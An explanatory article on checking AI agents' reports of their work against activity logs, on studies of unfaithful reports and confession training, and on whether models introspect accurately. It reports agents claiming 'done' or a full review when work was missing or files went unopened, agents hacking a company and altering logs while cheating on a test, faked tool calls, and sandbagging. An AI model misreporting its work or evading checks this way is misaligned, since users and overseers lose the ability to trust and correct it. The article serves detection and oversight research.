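A model working as an agent usually ends a task by reporting what it changed, what it tested and whether the work is complete. This is the easiest kind of self-report to verify, because a checker can compare it with the activity log, much as an investigator compares testimony with notes the witness made at the time. The log is often better evidence than such notes, because the agent did not write it.

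### From report to log

A check can follow these steps:

1. Keep the log where the agent can't edit it, with the complete output of every command and a copy of each version of the files.
2. Split the report into claims that could each be true or false. "Done" counts as a claim that everything the user asked for is finished.
3. Work out what the log should contain if a claim is true, then look for it. The evidence must concern the same file, version and conditions as the claim.
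4. Label each claim *supported*, *contradicted*, *overstated* (the log supports only something weaker) or *uncheckable* (the log lacks the evidence needed to decide).
5. Rate how much harm a false claim would do to someone who relied on it, and count the labels separately for each level of severity.
6. Go through the request and the log for anything important that the report leaves out, such as a failed command or an unopened file.

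Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a button that exports invoices to a spreadsheet. The agent replies:

> I added an export button to the invoices page. All tests pass. Exporting 10,000 invoices takes 1.8 seconds. The export works for every customer. The button displays correctly on phones.

| Claim | Evidence in the log | Label | Severity if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added the button | The saved change puts it on the right page | Supported | High |
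| All tests pass | The agent ran a build, which succeeded, and no tests | Contradicted | High |
| 10,000 invoices take 1.8 seconds | That was the time for 1,000 invoices; 10,000 took 21 seconds | Contradicted | Medium |
| Works for every customer | The agent exported the invoices of one customer | Overstated | High |
| Displays correctly on phones | The agent opened the page at phone size, but the log did not keep the image | Uncheckable | Low |

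A build turns source code into a program that can run, while tests check whether the program behaves as intended. The tests might well pass if somebody ran them. But "all tests pass" implies that the agent ran them, and a complete log shows that it didn't. (The checker should first make sure that the build command doesn't run the tests automatically.)

The log supports one of the three high-severity claims. This count is more useful than a score of one in five for the whole report, because the agent could raise that score by adding trivial true statements. A faithful report would have read: "I added the button and the build succeeded, but I have not run the tests. I tried the export with one customer's invoices. It took 1.8 seconds for 1,000 and 21 seconds for 10,000."

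### What coding agents misreport

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations between developers and coding agents. They began with cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the mistake. Two of the researchers compared each disputed claim with the log and classified 339 of them by type, with a few falling under more than one.

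| Type | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after sending the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | A to-do list with 14 items, when it had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Blaming one component for silent audio without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of the previous version |

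Many of these reports described real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but the user's proposal was linked to a copy of the project in a different repository. Another agent ran a code checker and kept only one line of its output, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean", although that line shows only that the check ran. A later check found a formatting error.

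Agents overstated their success in several ways. In 110 claims, part of the promised work was missing. In 71, the code failed under a condition that the claim covered, and in 56 the agent treated an intermediate step as proof that a feature worked. One agent tested a plugin only with a simulated version of the program it was meant for and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

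The 69 percent covers only errors that users noticed and agents admitted. Users are more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a figure from the wrong test, so overstated success is probably a smaller share of all errors. To find out how common unfaithful reports are, Yang and colleagues checked a separate random sample of 435 reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37 percent) and two or more in 100. The developers had all chosen to publish their logs from public projects, so the rate inside companies may differ.

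Dealing with a challenged claim typically took three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent activity. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases were much longer.

The researchers also built a program, FaithDetector, that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the log and look for the types of error they had found. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims and was right about 91 percent of the claims it flagged. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60 percent and was right about 79 percent of those it flagged. The same team defined the error types, labelled the reports and built the detector, so these figures may overstate how well it works.

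A checker can be too strict. In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards. But according to the log, the file was absent beforehand and the command, which normally creates it, had succeeded.

A developer who trains agents with such a detector also has to avoid rewarding vagueness. If the score penalises only false claims, an agent can do well by leaving out its real progress. Yang and colleagues suggest testing a scoring system on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one that hedges everything. All three should get the same credit for the work, but the faithful report should get the best score for reporting.

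### Files that nobody opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test that measures false reports under controlled conditions. In each of its five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a set of mathematical proofs, the agent must review a collection of files and report how it did so. All the files fit in every model's context window. The researchers used a very lenient standard for whether a file had been read, counting it if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results.

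Twelve models each did every task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the tasks. In 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. A judge model then sorted the reports on these incomplete reviews. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Runs with every file read | Incomplete: gap disclosed | Incomplete: gap not mentioned | Incomplete: falsely claimed full review |
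|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Grok rarely made an explicit false claim, but it usually didn't mention the gap. A checker who looked only for false statements would miss most of its misleading reports, which is why the last step of the procedure matters.

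The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that read every file missed 32 percent of them, agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent, and agents that disclosed the gap missed 77 percent. Detection depended on whether the agent had read the relevant lines, not on whether it made a false claim. Agents reported a defect 83 percent of the time when they had read those lines and 2 percent of the time when they hadn't. Disclosure still matters because it lets the user ask for the rest of the review, which a user who has been told that the review is complete has no reason to do.

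Some agents can pass parts of a task to other agents. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to do this, more reviews covered every file. But 83 to 100 percent of the reports on reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, did not disclose that files had been left out.

These rates come from five demanding tasks, which the researchers developed mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. Smaller collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and most of the models now have newer versions. The results are therefore better evidence that the problem exists across developers than of how often a user will encounter it.

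The method also works only if the log is genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which agents that were supposed to be isolated hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read their logs and experimented with altering them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

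### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Agents can now run experiments and write them up as research papers. In a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, nine agents wrote 135 such papers, and a judge model passed only 21 of them on research integrity. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files to check whether the agents had invented their results.

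Of these numbers, 45 were settings or other non-results. The files supported 158 of the remaining 211. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the files as the value of something else. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimate that about 81 percent of unsupported numbers are of this kind. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another reported the baseline method's result as the new method's. A third reported a multiplier of 1.57, which in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken. The researchers found no source for the other six unsupported numbers, but an agent may have calculated some of them without saving the result.

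A search for the number itself can't catch these errors, because it finds a match. In this study it accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to each matching entry in the files:

score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

C is the set of words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words that label the entry. The score rises with the number of shared words and falls when the labels are long and generic. The program then repeats the comparison with ten slightly altered numbers. It certifies the original number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of all ten altered numbers. One paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749, which matched an entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a score of 0.38, so the program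 certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify it.

Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 were correct, but it certifies only about a quarter of all results. Among those it left uncertified, people could trace 72 percent in the first set of papers and 57 percent in a second set that the researchers had held back. A check therefore needs the label "uncheckable", because treating every uncertified number as false would be wrong for more than half of them.

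The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence that the human checkers had seen. It accepted 95 percent of the supported numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7. All 19 were real numbers from the wrong source. Numbers that both methods accepted were almost always right. A checker can therefore use the program to certify the numbers it can, and the model to decide which of the rest a person should look at first.

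### Developers' own results

Developers now test for false reports before releasing a model. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog summarising Anthropic's June 2026 system card, one test has models summarise a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent for Fable 5 and 3.7 percent for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic reported that in its simulated sessions, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it had completed a task.

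Yet Fable 5 also falsely claimed a full review in 74 percent of its incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. Anthropic's test measures something different, because the failures are written into the session that the model has to summarise. In OverclaimBench, nothing draws attention to an unopened file, and the agent would have to compare the list of files with its own actions to notice the gap. Models may have become much better at reporting visible failures without becoming much better at looking for gaps.

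Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's internal measurements suggested that the model treated the situation as a test, and that this influenced a choice it made, in 35 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how the models' behaviour changed as a result. Until Anthropic provides one, a low rate of false claims in an audit is weaker evidence about ordinary use.

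### Reconstruction or reward

A false report of work can involve *invention*, where nothing in the log matches the claim; *misattribution*, where the result is real but belongs to something other than what the report says; or *overstatement*, where the work was done but supports only a weaker claim. These errors probably have different causes.

Invention most resembles filling a gap in memory. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes earlier Claude models that, when they lacked the needed tool, made up both a command and its output. What they wrote looked like a typical session with that tool.

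Misattribution resembles a failure of source monitoring. An agent's files may hold thousands of results with similar labels, and GPT-4.1 also confused familiar items that belonged to different pairs. But reward could also contribute, if agents tend to pick the number that makes their method look better. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not test this. One test would be to count how many of the misplaced numbers favour the agent's conclusion, since confusion alone should produce errors in both directions.

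Reward for apparent success explains overstatement better than faulty memory does. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If they had merely lost track of a few files, false claims should have been most common in nearly complete reviews. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the scoring in training often can't distinguish finished work from a convincing claim that it is finished. Harder tasks take more effort to do, but no more effort to claim as done. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims its o3 model made about its own actions.

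Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they offer another. If training tasks were easy enough that the model always finished them, it could have learned to end every task with a claim of completion, because that claim had always been true. This would more closely resemble what Bartlett's readers did when they made a story end as stories usually do. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by training copies of a model on the same difficult tasks, with and without a scorer that checks the log, and comparing their reports.

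OpenAI tried to correct o3's behaviour by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models on OverclaimBench were released later, but their reports were still misleading in 94 percent of incomplete reviews. Evidently, a model that admits when a task is impossible won't necessarily report honestly on one that was possible but tedious.

### Confessions

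If reward for the main answer encourages overstatement, a developer can ask for a second report that earns its reward separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model has answered, a system message requests a "confession" with three parts:

- a list of the instructions and goals that the answer should have met
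- an assessment of whether it met each one, with evidence
- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls

A separate model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, and nothing in the confession can reduce it.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length, which could fool a scorer that is bad at counting. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

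*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the OpenAI team, explains why a model that cheats in its answer might not cheat in its confession. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of passing a hard programming task by honest work and a 50 percent chance by tricking the scorer. Training then favours the trick. A false denial in the confession might also succeed half the time. But an honest admission is easy to write and verify, because the model can point to the line where it cheated. If the scorer accepts such admissions more than half the time, admitting the cheating gets more reward on average than denying it.

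The team tested this by deliberately using a weak scorer for both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the model got better at fooling the scorer in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate and eventually reported nearly every failure.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. This average alone doesn't show how likely the model is to confess after misbehaving, because it is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If the model had misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, it would have concealed about 22 percent of its misbehaviour, compared with about 7 percent if it had misbehaved in 60 percent of cases.

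The follow-up compares confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to identify the specific instruction it had broken. Results got worse on a test of *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly). There the model often admitted to giving wrong answers but left out that it did so to avoid a consequence of scoring well, and a reason is harder to check than an action.

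A model in confession training is in a similar position to a witness with immunity. An American court can compel people to testify about a crime they took part in by guaranteeing that prosecutors won't use the testimony against them, though they can still face charges for lying under oath. The model keeps the reward for its answer and gains nothing by lying about how it reached that answer. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line that pays people to turn themselves in and lets them keep what they stole.

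Witnesses granted immunity may say whatever prosecutors want to hear. A model could likewise learn to confess to things it hadn't done if the scorer favoured admissions. This doesn't seem to have been a large problem, since the model rarely confessed to bad behaviour that had not occurred, either before or after training.

Immunity also can't help witnesses report something they never noticed. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model had not recognised. The agent that sent its changes to the wrong repository would probably have confessed to nothing, because it had found no sign of a problem before the user pointed out that the proposal still showed conflicts. A confession is more likely to work when the model never opened a file, because it can compare the list of files with the log in its context if something prompts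 it to.

A confession may also omit a problem that the developer didn't think to ask about, even if the model answers every question honestly, as Barak and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments were small, and the evidence so far comes from the company that developed the method. For now, a confession is best used to decide where to begin checking the log. It will be more useful if the developer asks for specific things, such as every file the agent did not open and every test it did not run, because a program can then compare the answers with the log.

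## Checking a model's account of its own reasoning and internal states

An activity log can show that an agent opened a file, but not why it preferred one answer to another. People's reasons aren't recorded either, so psychologists check them indirectly. They change something that might influence a choice, measure whether it does, and then ask people why they chose as they did.

### Reasons people give

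*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean, moon" and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the share of intended answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers in other ways, for instance by saying that their mothers used Tide. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of students said they had probably had an effect. Even these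 reports were poor evidence of awareness, because for one target word more than twice as many students reported an influence as had probably been influenced, while for another nobody reported any influence.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a choice apply a general theory about what causes such choices and name a cause that fits, rather than remembering how they decided. The theory is often right, so people give accurate reasons when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

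An experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931 supports this explanation. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that it had helped and the real one had not.

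Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to misjudge their reasons, so their experiments don't show how often people do so in ordinary life. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptical readings of the stocking study mistake what introspection is about. For instance, a shopper might know that the last pair seemed best without knowing why.

### Choice blindness

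The stocking survey shows that position influenced the group, but not which individuals it influenced. To catch individual errors, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

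Participants noticed 13 percent of the 354 swaps at once, and at most 26 percent including those they mentioned only afterwards. Independent raters found that participants explained swapped faces with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real choices. Some participants cited features that only the swapped-in face had, while others described the face they had originally picked.

Later work suggests that these rates overstate choice blindness. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) swapped pictures on a computer while measuring the pupils of most of their 64 participants. People often noticed a swap without mentioning it, and their pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported the swap. The researchers consider this evidence conclusive, but pupils might also react to a mismatch that the person never consciously notices. Participants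 also identified many of the swaps only after learning about the trick, so they may have reconstructed some of what they said they had noticed.

In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) altered people's ratings of faces by three points on a ten-point scale. Participants missed nearly 41 percent of the changes. When the researchers revealed that they had altered some ratings and asked for the originals, though, participants gave the altered figure on only 3 percent of the trials. Most had evidently kept some memory of their own rating but had not used it to check the one they were shown.

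### When people are right about their reasons

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people can report some reasons accurately. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic, and then estimated how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers calculated the actual weights from the choices. Reported and calculated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in the two studies that used homes, and at 0.57 in a third that used films. About half of the people in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them.

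People might report their preferences accurately without introspection, by inferring them from the choices they remember making. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observers to judge the participants' weights accurately. Participants judged their own weights better than the observers did, which suggests that the participants had some information the choices alone did not provide.

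The attributes were in plain view and were plausible reasons for choosing a home, so Nisbett and Wilson would also have expected accurate reports. But they would have attributed the accuracy to a general theory about such choices, which an observer could also have applied. *People confabulate with high confidence* suggests another reason why the studies differ. The experimenters decoded people's choices from their brain activity and gave them false feedback about some of those choices. People confabulated confidently when the internal evidence for a decision was weak, and someone choosing between identical stockings has almost no such evidence.

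### How a model says it adds

The 2025 study that found a gate for familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimates the approximate size of the sum, and a parallel route works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

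This resembles the explanation "my mother uses Tide". The model was trained on many descriptions of how people add, and one of them is the most plausible answer to the question. Its own method developed as training adjusted the weights, and no text describes it. Checking the sum or working through the stated method on paper would not expose the false report, because both give 95.

### What a grounded self-report requires

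Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out criteria for a self-report that reflects a model's internal state:

- **Accuracy.** The description is true. The account of carrying the 1 fails this test.
- **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description. A model may correctly say that it is a transformer, the usual design for language models, only because training taught it to say so.
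- **Internality.** The state influences the description inside the network, without a detour through the model's visible output. A model that reads its own odd replies and infers that someone has tampered with it fails this test.

Lindsey adds a fourth criterion, that the model must represent internally that it is in a state before it describes that state in words. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may answer "I am thinking about love" only because the stimulation has made that word likely. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence on this point.

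### Injecting a concept

To test for grounding, researchers need to know what state the model is in, so Lindsey creates one:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about" a word, such as "dust", and record its activations just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activations for many other words. The remainder is a pattern that represents dust.
3. In a new conversation, explain that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and will do so on some trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
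4. Add the dust pattern to the activations while the model reads the question and replies.
5. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injected thought before naming it, and identifies the concept.
6. Repeat the question without an injection to measure false alarms.

The order required in step 5 matters because a model that had already written "dust" could infer the injection from its own words.

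With the best settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 identified the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, researchers injected the concept "ocean" and the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

To test whether injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. He found no increase in yes answers. The explanation in step 3 made a large difference. Without it, when he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", two of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept. Even a successful reply may contain confabulation, since the experiment offers no way to verify a remark that the thought felt "overly intense".

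Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually called it an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no such effect. The model was apparently checking the word against a trace of what it had been about to say, which the earlier injection had falsified.

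### Something unusual

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Lindsey's main experiment can't show whether a model detects that someone changed its activations or only that something is unusual, because both are true on every trial with an injection. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. They used open models because they had no access to Claude's internals.

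Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced the original pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. They also often labelled the obsession prompts as injections. This alone is weak evidence against them, because the only other answer was that nothing had happened. But when Singh and colleagues added "manipulation through the text" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also failed the three-way test. The models behaved rather like a witness who notices an odd detail but can't say where it came from.

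Singh and colleagues also examined tests in which researchers calculate a label from a model's activations and the model learns from examples to predict it. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B read short sentences about right and wrong actions. A simple classifier that received only the representations of the input words, before the rest of the network had processed them, predicted some of the labels at least as well as the model did. When the researchers changed another set of labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common answer. The model could therefore have passed the original test by reading the examples, without access to its own activations.

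They conclude only that these tests don't show that models can introspect, not that models can't. They also doubt that better accuracy could show it, because a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeds a limit would detect injections reliably without representing its own state in any richer sense. Distinguishing introspection from this kind of detection would require evidence about the mechanism.

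### Whether and where

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for such a mechanism in three small open models. They showed each model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which one had changed. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own output as a clue. Averaged over six kinds of label, the models named the right position in 44 to 66 percent of injected trials, compared with 10 percent for guessing a position at random.

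Among the model's *attention heads*, the units that move information between tokens, thirty-two "gate" heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a change at all, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer affected which position it named. When the researchers combined gate signals from an injection at one position with router signals from an injection at another, the model named the router's position in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gate's position in 3 to 5 percent. When they set the gate heads to their normal values, the model answered "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried the position. A model can therefore hold information about a change without reporting it, much as the gate for familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku works separately from the recall of facts.

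Zou and colleagues reply to the criticism partly by definition, arguing that under Lindsey's criteria, detecting an internal anomaly is a form of introspective access if the report is grounded and internal. Their experiments also count against the simplest version of the criticism, because the models could not find the position when the researchers used random patterns as strong as the injected concepts, or when they wrote the concept's name into the text. But the experiments did not include a prompt like the obsession instruction, so the models might still have confused the two kinds of manipulation. The accuracy figures also overstate how well the models locate concepts in general, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best.

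### When choosing and reporting use the same parts

An injected concept is an artificial disturbance, but users usually want to know what led a model to a decision. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make decisions for known reasons. The model learned to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. For example, it might pick a washing machine for Gregor Samsa by weighing five attributes, such as noise and price. The researchers had drawn the weights at random, so the model could not infer them from general knowledge of what people like in a washing machine.

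The training examples contained only choices, not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute.

| Training steps | Correlation between choices and intended weights | Correlation between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model therefore learned to choose well long before it could describe how it chose. Smaller Qwen models also learned the choices but never gave accurate reports, and two of them tended to report the opposite of the truth.

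Atkinson and colleagues then looked for an internal sign of accurate reporting. They taught new characters to the early and late versions of the model, which produced 32 matched pairs of models. The models in each pair chose about equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The overlap between the two patterns of contributions averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

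In the accurate models, the contributions to choosing and to reporting both peaked at layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate models, the contributions to reporting also peaked at layer 38, but those to choosing peaked at layer 49. The researchers suspect that a preference has to be stored early enough for the model's existing mechanisms for describing things to use it. As this explanation predicts, a 14-billion-parameter model's reports became much more accurate when they restricted training to roughly the first quarter to half of its layers.

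The measure does not require anyone to understand the report, so in principle it could apply to claims that nobody can check. But so far it separates groups rather than individual models, because the scores overlap, so a low score is not strong evidence that a report is wrong. Nobody knows whether it would work for preferences more complicated than five fixed weights.

Another possibility is to train models directly on self-reports. Some models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and the software can record exactly which experts received it. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to answer questions such as which expert layer 17 ranked highest for a given word. With 256 experts, a guess is almost never right. The models learned to report this and similar internal facts without losing their other abilities. These answers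 can be checked against exact records, unlike most claims about reasons, but success at this task doesn't establish that a model will explain its decisions more accurately.

### Asking can change the state

Researchers sometimes ask models to rate their own states numerically, for instance in studies of AI welfare. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with internal measurements in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They built probes to measure how far a model's activations lie along a direction that separates, for example, happy replies from sad ones. During 800 conversations, they read the probes, asked the model to rate a state such as its happiness from 0 to 9, and read the probes again at the start of the answer.

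The question shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value when the conversation continued without the question. A neutral question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as far. The ratings followed the state after the question much more closely than the state before it. Where ratings and probes were clearly related, the probe score before the question explained 2 percent of the variation in ratings, and the score after it explained 13.6 percent.

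Pushing the activations along a probe's direction usually moved the rating the expected way, so the ratings were not arbitrary. But they were unspecific, since a rating followed its own probe more closely than the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. Llama 3.1 8B's happiness rating, for example, mostly tracked the probe for interest. The probes may measure the tone of a reply rather than a state behind it, and larger models might do better. Even so, a rating is poor evidence of the state a model was in before someone asked. Martorell and Bianchi did not test ratings of confidence, but a separate question about confidence might have a similar effect.

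### A procedure for testing explanations

A tester can combine these methods:

1. Save a copy of the conversation before asking for an explanation. If the model's activations are accessible, record them at this point too.
2. Ask for the reason, then write down what should happen if it is true and what should happen if it is false.
3. Change the supposed cause in fresh copies of the conversation and see whether the decision changes. Then change something the explanation left out.
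4. Give an outside observer, either a person or another model, the same text without the explanation, and ask for the likely reason.
5. If the claim concerns an internal state, change the state directly. Include trials with no change and trials that change only the prompt.

Suppose a model compares three bids for fitting out the Leeds office. It recommends firm C, the last on the list, "because of its safety record". In 100 repetitions it recommends C 80 times. The tester then runs two further sets of 100, with these invented results:

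| Change | Prediction if safety decided it | Recommendations of C |
|---|---|---|
| Give all three firms the same safety record | Far fewer | 78 |
| List C first instead of last | About the same | 35 |

The model's choice depended on the order of the list and hardly at all on the safety record, much as position influenced which stockings shoppers chose. If the observer also names the safety record, the model has given the explanation anyone would guess from the bids.

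Changing one attribute at a time can mislead when several attributes are each enough to produce the decision. If C also had the lowest price, it might still win after the safety records were made equal, even though its safety record alone would have been enough. The remedy is to vary all the attributes across many sets of bids and calculate the weight of each, as Morris and colleagues did with homes.

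If the tests had confirmed that the safety record drove the recommendation, and the observer had predicted this too, the model's explanation would be accurate, but there would be no evidence that the model drew on anything beyond the text. An accurate explanation is enough for someone who only wants to know what drove this recommendation. Whether the model drew on more than the text matters when nobody can run the tests, because an explanation based on plausibility will be wrong whenever the real cause is unlikely. The model's explanations must be more accurate than the observer's to show that it has better information about itself. Singh and colleagues cite a standard that Song and colleagues proposed for this comparison, which requires the model to be more reliable about itself than any method an outsider could apply with the same amount of computation or less.

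Instead of relying on the model's explanation, developers can also use a separate tool to translate its internal activity into text. This translation, too, can be fluent but wrong, so developers should change the activity and check whether the translation changes to match.
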